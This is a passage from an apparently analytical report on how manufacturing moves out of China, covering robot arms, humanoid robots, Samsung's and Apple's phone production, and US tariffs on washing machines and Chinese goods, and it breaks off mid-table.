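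The last row is from the federation's *World Robotics 2026*, as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation's earlier figures come from Vision Systems Design's *Robotics industry report shows record growth for in 2013* (2014), IFR's *China Seeking to Join the Top 10 Robotics Nations by 2020* (2016), USITC (2019), IFR's *China aims for global leadership in robotics*, China Daily, Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* and IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Home shares before 2023 could be off by a few points. The Japanese trade magazine AEI gives 22 per cent for 2017, and IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) now gives 30 per cent for 2020.

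Foreign firms took the second step by building robots in China for Chinese customers. The federation counts these robots as foreign, so the last column is based on ownership rather than location. If output is counted by where the robots are made, China almost certainly reached the half-output date before 2024, when Chinese companies won half the market.

Chinese robot makers came after the American and Japanese ones, and they sold best to less demanding customers. In 2016 they had only 13 per cent of robot sales to China's car plants, according to IFR's *Robots*. In 2024 they outsold foreign makers overall but still had only 31 per cent of sales to car plants.

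Foreign makers lost market share without losing sales. They sold about 123,000 robots in China in 2020 and about 127,000 in 2024, while Chinese makers' sales rose from 45,000 to about 168,000. Nearly all the growth went to Chinese companies, much as the new Chinese notebook plants had mostly made additional notebooks. Foreign makers can still compete when the market suits them. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that their sales rose 27 per cent in 2025 and the Chinese share slipped from 57 to 55 per cent.

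### The 2020 targets and the purchase of Kuka

Beijing had wanted this to happen sooner. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, listed robots as one of ten priority fields. The head of China's machinery federation announced a target of 100,000 domestically produced robots a year by 2020, and the chief executive of the robot maker Siasun expected Chinese firms to have half the home market by then. A technical roadmap accompanying the plan also set a target of 50 per cent for 2020, rising to 70 per cent for 2025. But Chinese makers shipped 45,347 robots in 2020. They reached half the market four years late and were 15 percentage points short of the 2025 goal.

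Midea, a Chinese maker of household appliances, tried a quicker route by bidding for the German robot-arm maker Kuka in 2016. The deal was worth about €4.5 billion, and Midea owned about 95 per cent of Kuka by early 2017. Kuka, ABB, Fanuc and Yaskawa together held about 60 per cent of the Chinese market around 2018, according to I-Connect007's *Global and China Industrial Robot Industry Report, 2019-2025*. The Chinese share in the federation's series didn't jump after the purchase, so the federation evidently still counted Kuka as foreign. Midea had bought designs, customers and engineers, but gears, the main obstacle for Chinese robots according to the same report, still came largely from abroad.

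### Leaderdrive and Harmonic Drive

The strain-wave gear has followed the same path as the robot arm. An American, C. Walton Musser, invented it in the 1950s, and Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, founded in 1970, became the leading producer. Its gears went to Mars on NASA's Pathfinder and Curiosity missions, according to *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an interview published by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

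Zuo Yuyu founded Leaderdrive in 2011, according to Humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. The company also gives that date, so SemiAnalysis's date of 2003 looks wrong. In 2018, Chinese robot arm makers still depended heavily on imported gears. Leaderdrive's stated capacity has since risen from over 500,000 gears a year, in Automate's *Leader Harmonious Drive Systems Co. Ltd*, to over a million, in a profile for the World Robot Conference in Beijing. The company claims more than 60 per cent of the Chinese market, while outside estimates are 30 and 90 per cent.

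Leaderdrive's selling point was affordability. The quality of its gears is harder to judge from outside because most of the evidence comes from the company, such as its more than 160 patents, high claimed accuracy and, according to Industrial Automation India's *Suzhou Green Harmonic Drive Technology*, over 1,800 customers. None of this shows how many millions of flexes the steel cup will survive, though so many customers would be unlikely to keep buying a gear that failed early. According to the company's dates, a well-funded newcomer in the world's largest robot market needed about 14 years to reach this position.

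### What electric cars gave the humanoid makers

Chinese humanoid makers had a much shorter wait for suppliers, because other industries had already created most of them. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) traces those suppliers to the car and drone industries. When the carmaker BYD launched its first fully electric car in 2011, annual electric car sales in China were 8,159. By 2024 China was building 31.3 million vehicles a year, about 12.8 million of them electric or plug-in hybrid.

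That growth supported firms such as Inovance, which makes motors and the electronics that drive them, and Sanhua, which made cooling systems for electric cars and is the reported Optimus supplier. Such firms can reuse coil-winding machines, battery lines and trained staff for humanoids. They can also spread factory costs over millions of cars while robot orders are still in the thousands. Drone makers had meanwhile built up more than 3,000 suppliers of smaller parts, including light motors.

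Unitree, now one of the two largest humanoid makers, began with four-legged robots. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, had worked for the drone maker DJI and built a cheap robot dog for his master's thesis. Unitree sold its first model for $45,000 in 2018. A simpler one followed in 2021, starting at $2,700, and today's starts at about $1,600. Building these robots gave the company years of practice in making actuators before it sold any humanoids. Its G1 humanoid now costs about $27,300 before tax. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate a gross margin of 67 per cent, which implies a production cost of only about $9,000, though the G1 is much smaller than Optimus.

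Unitree also avoided strain-wave gears, the part that had taken Leaderdrive so long. Its joints use a large motor and a planetary gearbox with a ratio of less than 20 to 1. In this simple design, small gears circle a central one. Such gearboxes cost up to 80 per cent less than strain-wave gears, and many workshops can cut the gears on ordinary machines.

The drawback was heat, because with less gearing the motor must produce more of the torque itself. That takes more current, and doubling the current quadruples the heat in the coils. Early G1s could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds, and then needed about half an hour to cool down. Unitree appears to have reduced the overheating by smoothing the motor's magnetic pull, packing more copper into the coils and adding fans. Knuhtsen and colleagues had no endurance test results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.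 A company outside China could copy the design and do without the strain-wave gear, but larger motors would probably need more Chinese magnets.

### Humanoid shipments in 2025 and 2026

Unitree shipped 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, according to China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026), which summarises state media reporting. That was more than a third of Morgan Stanley's worldwide total for the year. Chinese companies made up to 90 per cent of that total.

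Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a count of more than 40,000 from another Chinese body. The higher totals may include wheeled machines or robots delivered to partners and training centres, and Chinese trade bodies have an interest in reporting large numbers.

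Estimates of China's share differ much less. Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts Chinese vendors' share at more than 97 per cent, as does Tao and Zhang's report. All other countries together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in six months on the lowest count and roughly 1,200 on the highest. China also accounted for more than 85 per cent of demand.

### Eleven years with the largest home market

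Chinese companies took eleven years to raise their share of China's robot market, the world's largest, from a quarter to more than half, with state support for most of that time. Their share was about the same in 2020 as in 2013, despite five years of Made in China 2025, and then roughly doubled by 2024.

State support alone can't explain that pattern. Sinolytics, using the federation's data, reports that demand jumped by about 60 per cent in 2021, and the share rose after that. Foreign makers barely increased their sales over the next few years, and by then Chinese firms could offer usable arms and, increasingly, gears. Subsidies may have kept those firms in business until this opportunity came, as Japan's tax breaks for robot buyers had helped its makers in the 1970s.

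A country with a smaller market would find this harder to repeat. American factories installed about 38,500 robots in 2025, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (李, 2026). Even if American companies had made all of them, they would have built fewer than Chinese makers did in 2020, when those makers had just over a quarter of the Chinese market.

The shift to China was much faster for humanoids than for robot arms. Unitree began selling the G1 in 2024, and two years later Chinese firms had almost the entire world market for humanoids. They had no established foreign makers to displace, and most of their suppliers were already in business. The United States has some suppliers, but its humanoid makers face Chinese competitors that are already producing in the thousands.

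## How Samsung and Apple moved phone production out of China

Phones are the clearest example of production leaving China. In all the moves described so far, Chinese factories gained or kept the work. Samsung closed its last Chinese phone plant in 2019, ten years after opening its first in Vietnam. Apple's contract manufacturers began assembling iPhones in India in 2017 and now make about a quarter of all iPhones there.

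### Samsung's ten years

In 2010 Samsung planned to make about 270 million phones, more than half of them in China. It expected 73 million from its plant in Huizhou, 70 million from Tianjin and 7 million from Shenzhen, according to *Samsung Boosting Handset Output in China to Beat Nokia* (Kim, 2010). The new plant in Bac Ninh, in northern Vietnam, was due to make 38 million.

Samsung built its Vietnamese plants quickly. Vietnam approved the first plant in May 2008 and it started operating in April 2009, according to *サムスンのベトナム進出とその影響* (Bui, 2016), a study based partly on factory visits. Vietnam approved the second plant, about 30 kilometres away, in March 2013, and it opened a year later. Samsung already knew how to make phones, and Vietnam gave it free land and four years without corporate tax.

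The table shows how production shifted. The 2011 figures are from the Hanoi Times, and the early 2015 figures are from Cho (2015), *50% of Samsung Mobile Phones Made in Vietnam*. The 2017 figure is from Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone production is moving out of China*, and the Vietnamese share for 2019 is from the Hanoi Times' *58% of Samsung smartphone revenue comes from Vietnam*. The 2020 row adds up plant figures from DIGITIMES, and the last row is a Counterpoint estimate in The Japan Times (2025).

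| Year | Samsung's own plants in China | Samsung's plants in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (plan) | 150 million phones, 56% of the total | 38 million, 14% |
| 2011 | 126 million in the two main plants | no figure |
| Early 2015 | no figure | 50% |
| 2017 | 63 million in Huizhou alone | no figure |
| 2019 | production ended by October | about 50% of smartphones and tablets |
| 2020 | none | 182 million, 51% |
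| 2025 | none | about 60% |

The 50 per cent for early 2015 may be too high. SamMobile's *Samsung will reportedly ramp up production at Vietnam facilities* (2015) cites a Korean report that Vietnam made only 30 per cent of Samsung's smartphones that year and would overtake China for the first time in 2016, with 40 per cent. Cho's figure includes basic phones, which could explain some of the gap. Bui also gives about half, but as a share of capacity. Vietnam therefore overtook China between 2014 and 2016, five to seven years after the first plant opened.

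Samsung reached its half-output date by the end of 2018 at the latest. By then it had closed its Shenzhen and Tianjin factories, leaving only Huizhou, which made 63 million phones in 2017, well under half of the 150 million planned for China in 2010. The date was probably earlier, because the Tianjin factory had only 2,600 workers left when it closed.

The ten years Samsung took to leave China are a poor guide to how fast it could have left, because for much of that time it wasn't trying to. Bui found in 2015 that Samsung was maintaining production in China while it expanded in Vietnam. That changed as its position in the Chinese market weakened. Counterpoint reports that Samsung's share of the market fell from 19.7 per cent in 2013 to below 1 per cent in 2019, while average monthly pay at Huizhou rose from $274 in 2008 to $832 in 2018. Samsung then shut all three plants within about two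 years. It didn't move some of their production elsewhere, because Chinese customers had stopped buying those phones. Chinese contractors also continued to make some Samsung phones in China.

### Where the Vietnamese plants get their parts

Samsung took part of its supply chain to Vietnam. Its battery affiliate opened a plant beside the first phone factory in July 2010, a year after approval. The camera module plant took longer. Vietnam approved it in late 2013, and Bui found it still in trial production in March 2015. Many independent Korean suppliers followed, and Samsung asked some of them to supply nobody else, according to the New Zealand Asia Institute's briefing *Samsung’s Reconstruction of its Global Production Networks* (2023). Chou's *Samsung handset supply chain in northern Vietnam* finds that Samsung and its affiliates there still rely heavily on Korean suppliers.

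Vietnamese companies got little of this work. Bui counted five Vietnamese companies among the about 180 suppliers to Samsung's Vietnamese operations in 2015, and they sold things like cardboard and string. B-Company's *Electronics manufacturing* gives a later count of 35 to 39 Vietnamese tier 1 suppliers, which still sell mainly packaging, printing and consumables.

NZAI estimates that nearly 80 per cent of the materials used in Samsung's plants in Vietnam are imported. The closest figures on where those imports come from cover Vietnam's whole electronics industry. Rhodium Group's *China and the Future of Global Supply Chains* finds that in 2023 South Korea supplied 28 per cent of the industry's imported inputs, China 25 per cent and Japan 17 per cent. If Samsung's imports followed the same pattern, about a fifth of its plants' materials would come directly from China. The true share may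 be lower because Samsung buys so much from Korean companies, but Korean parts can also contain Chinese materials.

The lower tiers of the supply chain were the hardest to move. NZAI describes a screw factory that followed Samsung from China to Vietnam. The factory's own suppliers found it difficult to follow, partly because Vietnam couldn't produce the plastic and steel they needed. Moving a complete supply chain for such a cheap part was too costly and risky to be worthwhile. Precision had little to do with the difficulty, since screws are among the simplest phone parts.

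Samsung also kept buying in China. In 2021, after it closed its phone plants there, nearly 13 per cent of its supplier sites were still in China, compared with 14 per cent in Vietnam and over 30 per cent in South Korea, according to MacroPolo's *Supply Chain Diversification in Asia* (2022). These are counts of factories, so they don't show how much Samsung bought from each. Samsung's Chinese subsidiary reported purchases of $27.7 billion in Greater China in 2018, but that figure covers all the group's products, including chips.

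Samsung could nevertheless leave China more completely than most companies because it owned its assembly plants, its affiliates made batteries, cameras and displays, and many of its other suppliers were in South Korea. Apple had none of these advantages, and in the same year 42 per cent of its suppliers' sites were in mainland China.

### Apple's Indian iPhones

Apple started in India with a single model, the low-priced iPhone SE. Counterpoint explains that assembling phones there reduced import tariffs and helped Apple sell to Indian customers. Apple added the 6S in 2018 and the X in 2019, but for several years India made only a small share of all iPhones.

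India made 6 per cent of the world's iPhones in 2022 and should make 26 per cent in 2026, according to Counterpoint estimates in Reuters' *India Proposes Extending Tax Breaks For Contract Manufacturing* (2026). *India's premium shift shields Apple from decade-low smartphone slump* (Hsiao, 2026) also gives a share of roughly one in four. Most of the increase had taken place by 2025, when India reportedly made 55 million iPhones (Business Today, *Ahead of Apple’s September 9 event, seven verified facts*, 2026). That would be 24 per cent of the total if Apple's production was still near its 2015 level of 230 million.

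Apple sent much of this production to the United States, and by June 2025 more than half of the iPhones it was sending there came from India (Gordon 2025, *Why reviving U.S. tech manufacturing is harder than you think*). Apple had therefore passed the half-output date for the American market about eight years after the first Indian iPhone, and about three years after India's share of world production was 6 per cent.

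India still makes far less than half of the world's iPhones, and its share is growing more slowly than before. Kanchwala reports in *Apple To Raise India's iPhone Production Share To 30-35% Within Five Years* that an Indian official expects the share to reach only 30 to 35 per cent in that time. This need not mean that Indian factories are struggling to expand. The economist Yuqing Xing suggested to Gordon that India could supply its own market and the American one while China supplied the rest. Apple has much less reason to move production of phones sold in other countries, because American tariffs don't apply to them.

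Indian factories add much less to an iPhone than these shares suggest. Business Today's *India assembles 1 in 4 iPhones* (2026) notes that assembly is only a small share of the phone's value. Foxconn reportedly earns about $14 per phone, so Indian plants that only assembled iPhones would add about 2.5 per cent of the production cost. The actual figure should be higher because some component makers have opened Indian factories, but India still gets 34 per cent of its imported electronics inputs from China.

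The Indian government has paid for some of this growth by giving smartphone makers 4 to 6 per cent of the value of their additional sales, according to Rhodium. In July 2026 it abolished import duties of 5 and 7.5 per cent on a range of phone and electronics components, according to TechNews' *再逼蘋果擴大 iPhone 在地生產，印度取消部分電子零件進口關稅* (2026). A draft law would also exempt foreign companies that supply machinery to their Indian contractors from certain taxes until 2041, a change Apple had lobbied for. Abolishing the duties makes it cheaper to assemble phones in India, but it also reduces the incentive to make the parts there.

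Bringing in staff was harder than importing parts. According to Rhodium, Beijing reportedly stopped Foxconn from transferring Chinese employees to its iPhone factories in India, whereas Taiwan's notebook makers had been able to send their own managers to China. The restriction must have made it harder to pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and can't easily write down. India's output still grew rapidly.

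### Bloomberg's eight-year forecast

In September 2022, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that moving 10 per cent of Apple's production capacity out of China would take about eight years. It put China's share of iPhone production at roughly 98 per cent at the time. 9to5Mac's *Reducing Apple’s dependence on China by just 10% would take eight years* quotes the analysts, Steven Tseng and Woo Jin Ho, who argued that China's supply chain would be difficult to replicate and that Apple could lose access to it by leaving. AppleInsider's *Apple will take a decade to move just some production* noted at the time that Bloomberg had not explained how it reached the eight-year estimate.

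Bloomberg's forecast was badly wrong about iPhone assembly. India's share rose by 20 percentage points in four years on Counterpoint's figures, four times the pace Bloomberg expected, and the first ten points took no more than three years. The two sources disagree about the starting point. Bloomberg put China's share at 98 per cent, which leaves at most 2 per cent for India, while Counterpoint put India's share at 6 per cent. Starting from Bloomberg's figure would make the forecast look worse.

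The supply chain was hard to replicate, as the analysts said, but Apple didn't have to replicate it. Its contractors could assemble phones in India from parts made in China, just as the notebook makers had assembled computers in China from foreign parts. A phone is small and valuable, so shipping its parts to another country adds little to its cost.

If "production capacity" included the factories that make those parts, eight years could still be about right. MacroPolo found that mainland China's share of Apple's supplier sites fell from 47.9 per cent in 2019 to 42.4 per cent in 2021, but Apple was cutting its total number of sites by a quarter at the time. Many of the Chinese sites it dropped did labour-intensive work such as packaging. In 2021 it also added 14 Chinese suppliers, many of which made more advanced parts such as sensors and optical components.

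### McGee's fifteen years and $50 billion a year

McGee has made a much larger estimate that includes the parts. In an interview with the technology show TBPN on 9 June 2025, he said that ending Apple's dependence on China would take 15 years, if it was possible at all, and proposed that Apple spend $50 billion a year on it. TBPN Digest's *Patrick McGee* (2025) summarises the interview.

The main reason McGee gives is that every iPhone assembled in India still depends on parts from a supply chain centred on China. Money and automation wouldn't be enough to rebuild that chain elsewhere, because China has more industrial robots than all other countries combined, refines many of the critical metals and has experience at every stage of production. McGee also doubts that other countries could find the workers. Vietnam is too small. China's factories depended on people migrating within the country,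 and India ranked near the bottom of about 84 countries in a study of internal migration. McGee thinks India also lacks China's political commitment to manufacturing.

McGee suggests that Apple could find the $50 billion a year by halving its share buybacks, so the figure reflects what Apple can afford rather than the total cost of factories. It is also close to the $55 billion a year that Apple said it was investing in China by 2015, a rate it pledged in 2016 to keep up for five more years. Over 15 years, McGee's programme would cost $750 billion.

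McGee's argument about workers applies mainly to assembly, and India was already assembling about a quarter of iPhones at the time of the interview. The argument about parts is stronger, because even with Apple's help, Chinese companies took about nine years to account for a quarter of the iPhone's value. Rhodium's trade figures also show little movement away from China. China's share of world smartphone exports by value fell only from 50 per cent in 2017 to 47 per cent in 2023, while its share of exports of basic inputs, such as tempered glass and transistors, rose by four percentage points. Its share of exports of more complex components, including memory chips and circuit boards, fell from 19.2 to 16.9 per cent, but Rhodium attributes this to growth in Taiwan's chip exports and a weak market for memory chips.

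Fifteen years would be a reasonable guess if new companies had to learn everything Apple's Chinese suppliers know. It is probably too long if the existing suppliers build the new factories themselves, as Samsung's Korean suppliers did in Vietnam.

### Suppliers with plants abroad

Many of China's suppliers are now doing this. Boston Consulting Group examined 314 electronics manufacturers listed in Greater China and found that the share with production outside the region rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 56 per cent in 2026. *The electronics supply chain has crossed an inflection point* (Choi, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2026) reports that contract manufacturers moved first, at the request of large customers, and that component makers followed. Makers of circuit boards, batteries, connectors and mechanical parts moved the most. Display makers and some sensor makers moved less, because their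 processes are hard to learn and their customers take a long time to approve a new plant. Most chip factories did not move.

The authors estimate that a company can move labour-intensive assembly in 12 to 24 months. Samsung's first two Vietnamese plants were at the fast end of that range, each taking about a year from approval to operation. During its first two years, a new plant typically pays 15 to 25 per cent more for local parts than it would at home, and the premium shrinks as more suppliers arrive. In the authors' cost model, a new assembly plant in northern Vietnam costs 2.7 per cent of revenue more to run than one near Shenzhen in 2026, but slightly less by 2031.

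The rise from 12 to 56 per cent shows how many companies have gone abroad, but it is a poor guide to how much they make there. A company with one small plant in Thailand counts the same as one that has moved most of its production. The count also relies on announcements, so some of the plants may not be running yet. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on such moves, which gives it a reason to stress their urgency.

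It is also unclear how many of these manufacturers are from mainland China, because the published count is for "Greater China". That term usually includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the paper uses "Mainland China" separately. If a Taiwanese company moves a production line from Shenzhen to Vietnam, its customers depend less on production in China without depending more on Chinese firms. If a Shenzhen company makes the same move, its customers still depend on a Chinese firm.

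Rhodium finds that diversification away from China "almost always involves Chinese companies". These companies lead manufacturing investment in Southeast Asia and remain the main suppliers of parts and materials to many multinationals. Chinese phone brands have also moved assembly abroad. Oppo raised its output in India from 15 million phones in 2018 to 50 million in 2019, according to Counterpoint, faster than Apple's contractors have ever expanded there.

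A Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam or Thailand gives its customers some protection. It can often avoid tariffs on goods from China, and with enough parts in stock it could keep working if Chinese ports closed. Its employees also gain experience that stays in the country, although Samsung's record in Vietnam suggests that local companies benefit only slowly. The factory offers much less protection against the Chinese government, which can press the owner to hold back investment, machines or staff. Rhodium reports that Beijing has already told Chinese carmakers not to invest in India.

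Choosing non-Chinese suppliers wouldn't remove this risk entirely. Foxconn is Taiwanese, yet Beijing could reportedly keep its engineers out of India because they were Chinese citizens working in China. The plants that Optimus's suppliers are planning in Thailand could face the same problem if they need engineers from China.

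## How production responded to US tariffs on washing machines and Chinese goods

American tariffs were the main reason Samsung and its South Korean rival LG moved washing machine production, but only one of several reasons Samsung and Apple moved phone production. Between 2012 and 2018 the United States taxed imported washers in three rounds, and each time Samsung and LG moved production, first to China, then to Thailand and Vietnam, and finally to South Carolina and Tennessee.

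### Three moves in six years

The first two rounds of US tariffs on washing machines were antidumping duties, which a government charges on imports it finds are being sold at unfairly low prices. They apply only to goods from named countries, so a company can avoid them by exporting from a factory in another country.

Whirlpool, the largest American maker of washing machines, complained at the end of 2011 about washers from South Korea and Mexico. The Commerce Department imposed preliminary duties in mid-2012, and within about a year Samsung and LG were supplying most of their American customers from China. Whirlpool complained about washers from China in December 2015, and the department imposed preliminary duties the following July. It made them final in early 2017, at about 52 per cent for Samsung and 32 per cent for LG, but by then both companies had switched to Thailand and Vietnam.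 The move took only about six months, partly because they already made appliances in both countries.

In May 2017 Whirlpool asked for a tariff on washers from almost everywhere, which would leave its rivals no foreign country to move production to. President Trump approved the tariff in January 2018. From 7 February, importers paid 20 per cent on the first 1.2 million washers each year and 50 per cent on the rest.

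LG and Samsung had both announced US factories before the decision, LG in Tennessee in February 2017 and Samsung in South Carolina that June. Samsung took over a former Caterpillar plant and made its first washer there in January 2018, less than seven months after the announcement and a few weeks before the tariff took effect. LG built a new factory and started production in late 2018, about 21 months after its announcement.

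Those are the dates when the factories made their first washers. Because LG started so late, American factories probably didn't make half of the washers the two companies sold in the United States until 2019, about two years after the companies decided to move.

### Prices and jobs

*The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot, 2020) found that washer prices fell or barely changed after the first two rounds of tariffs, because Samsung and LG found other cheap places to build. After the third, in 2018, prices rose by nearly 12 per cent.

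Dryer prices rose as much as washer prices, although dryers weren't subject to the tariff. Shops often sell a washer and a matching dryer at the same price, so sellers could spread the increase over both. American brands raised their prices too. Counting these increases, Flaaen and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of tariff raised consumer prices by more than one per cent.

In an earlier version of the study, released in 2019, the economists found that Samsung, LG and Whirlpool were adding about 1,800 jobs, while consumers were paying about $1.5 billion a year more for washers and dryers. After subtracting the $82 million that the tariff raised for the government, each job cost roughly $800,000 a year.

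That figure fairly measures what shoppers paid, but not what it takes to move a factory. Much of the money went to manufacturers and shops as higher profits, and the job count leaves out jobs at suppliers. The cost was also temporary, because the tariff expired in February 2023, but both plants stayed open.

### Why washing machines moved so quickly

Samsung and LG were moving production of washers they already knew how to make. They had the designs, the test procedures, and engineers who had recently set up the same production in other countries. Customers also didn't have to approve a new supplier before buying a washer.

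A washing machine's steel cabinet and plastic tub are bulky and awkward to ship, but a factory can make them on ordinary presses and moulding machines. Motors, valves and circuit boards are harder to make but cheap to ship, so the new plants could go on importing them. The 2018 tariff covered only large parts, such as tubs and cabinets, and only above a quota. The United States already had a washing machine industry, with Whirlpool in Ohio and General Electric's former appliance business in Kentucky, so steel, plastics and trained workers were available.

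Companies could move final assembly of humanoid robots in much the same way, using existing buildings and imported parts. Moving actuator production would require different equipment, because the presses used to make washing machine cabinets can't cut strain-wave gears.

### How imports respond to a tariff over time

Two multinational companies with spare sites in several countries are not typical of trade as a whole. Economists measure the general response with the trade elasticity, the percentage change in imports for each one per cent change in their price including tariff. If the elasticity is 2, a tariff that raises the price by one per cent cuts imports by about two per cent.

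The effect of tariffs on trade is hard to measure because governments don't set tariffs at random. When imports of a product surge, domestic manufacturers lobby for protection, so high tariffs and high imports can appear together even if tariffs reduce trade.

Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, avoid this problem by using a World Trade Organization rule that a member must normally charge all other members the same tariff on a given product. If the United States raised its shoe tariff because of Chinese shoes, Portuguese shoes would face the higher tariff too, even though they hadn't prompted it. The study therefore excludes each country's ten largest suppliers and compares exports from minor ones, such as Portugal, with exports from countries like Mexico, whose separate trade agreements exempt them from the change. The data cover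 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018.

The elasticity is 0.76 after one year and settles at about 2 after seven to ten years. A 25 per cent tariff multiplies the price by 1.25, and imports are multiplied by that number raised to the power of minus the elasticity. This gives 1.25^−0.76 = 0.84 in the first full year, a fall of 16 per cent, and 1.25^−2 = 0.64 in the long run, a fall of 36 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with the study's estimates for individual years.

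| Years after the tariff change | Elasticity | Fall in imports from a 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 24% |
| 7 | 2.06 | 37% |
| 10 | 2.12 | 38% |

The jump between the fifth and seventh years is probably partly due to chance. The later estimates use far fewer observations, because customs codes change and many products can't be followed for a decade. With the usual margin of error, the ten-year fall could be between 28 and 46 per cent. But adjustment is clearly slow at every stage. Boehm and colleagues attribute this to the cost to companies of adjusting exports, which rises more than proportionally with the speed of adjustment.

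Older studies usually put the elasticity between 5 and 10. At 5, the same 25 per cent tariff would eventually cut imports by two-thirds. Boehm and colleagues got similarly high estimates when they compared trade levels across countries, but the estimates fell to about 1 once they allowed for lasting ties between each pair of countries. Countries that already trade a lot with each other tend to charge each other low tariffs, and the older method counted all of that trade as an effect of the low tariffs.

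The response also depends on the product. Across 11 broad groups, the long-run elasticity ranges from 0.75 to about 5. It is highest for leather goods and for textiles and clothing. Precision instruments are among the least responsive, which suggests that a tariff may not quickly shift the supply of robot sensors.

These figures suggest that halving imports in the long run would take a tariff of about 41 per cent, and halving them within a year about 150 per cent. Both estimates are rough, especially the second, which is far larger than the tariff changes countries normally make. They also depend on buyers having reasonable alternatives. A 25 per cent tariff would raise the cost of the Chinese parts for a second-generation Optimus from $46,000 to $57,500, still far below the $131,000 reported for parts from elsewhere. Closing the gap for the whole robot would take a tariff of about 185 per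 cent, though production of individual parts with a smaller price difference could move at a much lower rate.

The study's evidence on relocation is limited because it compares suppliers that pay the tariff with suppliers that don't. This comparison can show that buyers switched away from the first group, but not where all of the lost production went. If Americans buy fewer Chinese motors, the replacements may come from a factory in the United States or Vietnam.

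### Where trade went after the 2018 tariffs on China

Between 2018 and 2020, the United States put tariffs of up to 25 per cent on about two-thirds of its imports from China, raising the average rate on Chinese goods from about 3 to about 19 per cent. The Biden administration kept nearly all of these tariffs and added some of its own.

China's share of American goods imports fell from 21.6 per cent in 2017 to 16.5 per cent in 2022, as Alfaro and Chor (2023) report in *Global Supply Chains*. By 2023 it was about 14 per cent, and Mexico had overtaken China as the largest supplier. Vietnam's share roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022, to about 4 per cent. Over the same five years, China's share fell by nearly a quarter, somewhat more than the elasticity would predict for a tariff increase of this size. Companies may also have moved because of the pandemic, rising Chinese wages or fear of further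 tariffs.

Official figures overstate the fall in US imports from China because they mostly missed parcels worth up to $800, which could enter the country duty-free until 2025. Chinese online shops used this route heavily.

*Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* (Freund, Mattoo and colleagues, 2023) found that the countries replacing China in the American market tended to be deeply integrated into Chinese supply chains. Their imports from China were growing faster than other countries', especially in strategic industries. Mexico's gains are some evidence that production moved closer to the United States, but the study found no consistent evidence of reshoring.

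Luo, Kang and Di (2025), in *Global Supply Chain Reallocation and Shift under Triple Crises*, use monthly trade data from 2016 to 2023 to look for sectors in which American imports from a country and Chinese exports to that country rose together. Vietnam showed this pattern in machinery, chemicals, materials and miscellaneous goods between October 2018 and December 2019. After the pandemic began, Thailand and Malaysia showed it in several sectors, and Mexico showed it in transport equipment and farm products. By 2022 and 2023, Chinese machinery exports were rising to nearly every major trading partner except the United States and Japan.

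This is good evidence that the two kinds of trade grew together, but it doesn't prove that Chinese parts went into the goods Americans bought. Vietnam was also building roads and factories for its own use, and a Chinese excavator counts as machinery just as a motor does. Luo and colleagues also use a significance threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten, and they test so many combinations of country and sector that some of the matches will be accidents. The case is strongest for electronics, because Rhodium's figures directly measure how much Vietnam's factories buy from China.

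### Diversion and reshoring

Economists call it trade diversion when a tariff shifts orders from one foreign country to another. It can be friend-shoring but not reshoring, and American import figures overstate the change. Suppose a Chinese company sells a $100 motor assembly to an American buyer, then moves the last stage of production to Vietnam, using $70 of parts from China. Recorded imports from China fall by $100, while the value China adds falls by at most $30.

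Duties on washing machines from one country moved production to another low-cost country at little cost to consumers, while a tariff on washing machines from nearly all countries brought production to the United States at considerable cost. The 2018 tariffs on China also targeted one country, so it isn't surprising that they mainly moved production to other countries rather than to the United States.

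Diversion is also much easier than reshoring because there are many more suppliers to choose from. Karbevska, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network*, simulated this for electric cars, which use many of the same parts as robots. They built a network of 18,833 companies and sorted their products into about 1,100 categories. In the simulation, North American companies failed for only 13 products when they had to find an additional supplier outside China, but for 503 when they had to buy everything within North America.

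Both numbers are of little help in estimating how long a move would take. The simulation treats a product as replaceable if a company in the permitted region makes it, even if that company is a small workshop in Ohio that can't match the output of a Chinese factory. The results also depend on the accuracy of the supplier lists, which the researchers partly filled in by having a language model read company websites. The first number looks too low, given China's dominance in magnets. But even if both are far off, the difference between them is large enough to explain why companies facing a tariff on Chinese goods looked first to Vietnam and Mexico.

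Tariffs can discourage reshoring when they cover the parts that American factories need. *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018–2019 Tariffs on a Globally Connected U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Flaaen and Pierce, 2019) found that protection from imports slightly increased employment at American manufacturers, but more expensive inputs and retaliation by other countries more than cancelled the gain. A company assembling robots in Texas from Chinese actuators would face the same problem.

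### Seven changes in eighteen months

Until 2025, companies could plan around the tariffs on China because the main ones had hardly changed since early 2020. President Trump then used an emergency powers law to add new tariffs, which he changed repeatedly. The table shows the rate these added on most Chinese goods, on top of the tariffs imposed from 2018 to 2024.

| From | Additional tariff on most Chinese goods |
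|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10% |
| March 2025 | 20% |
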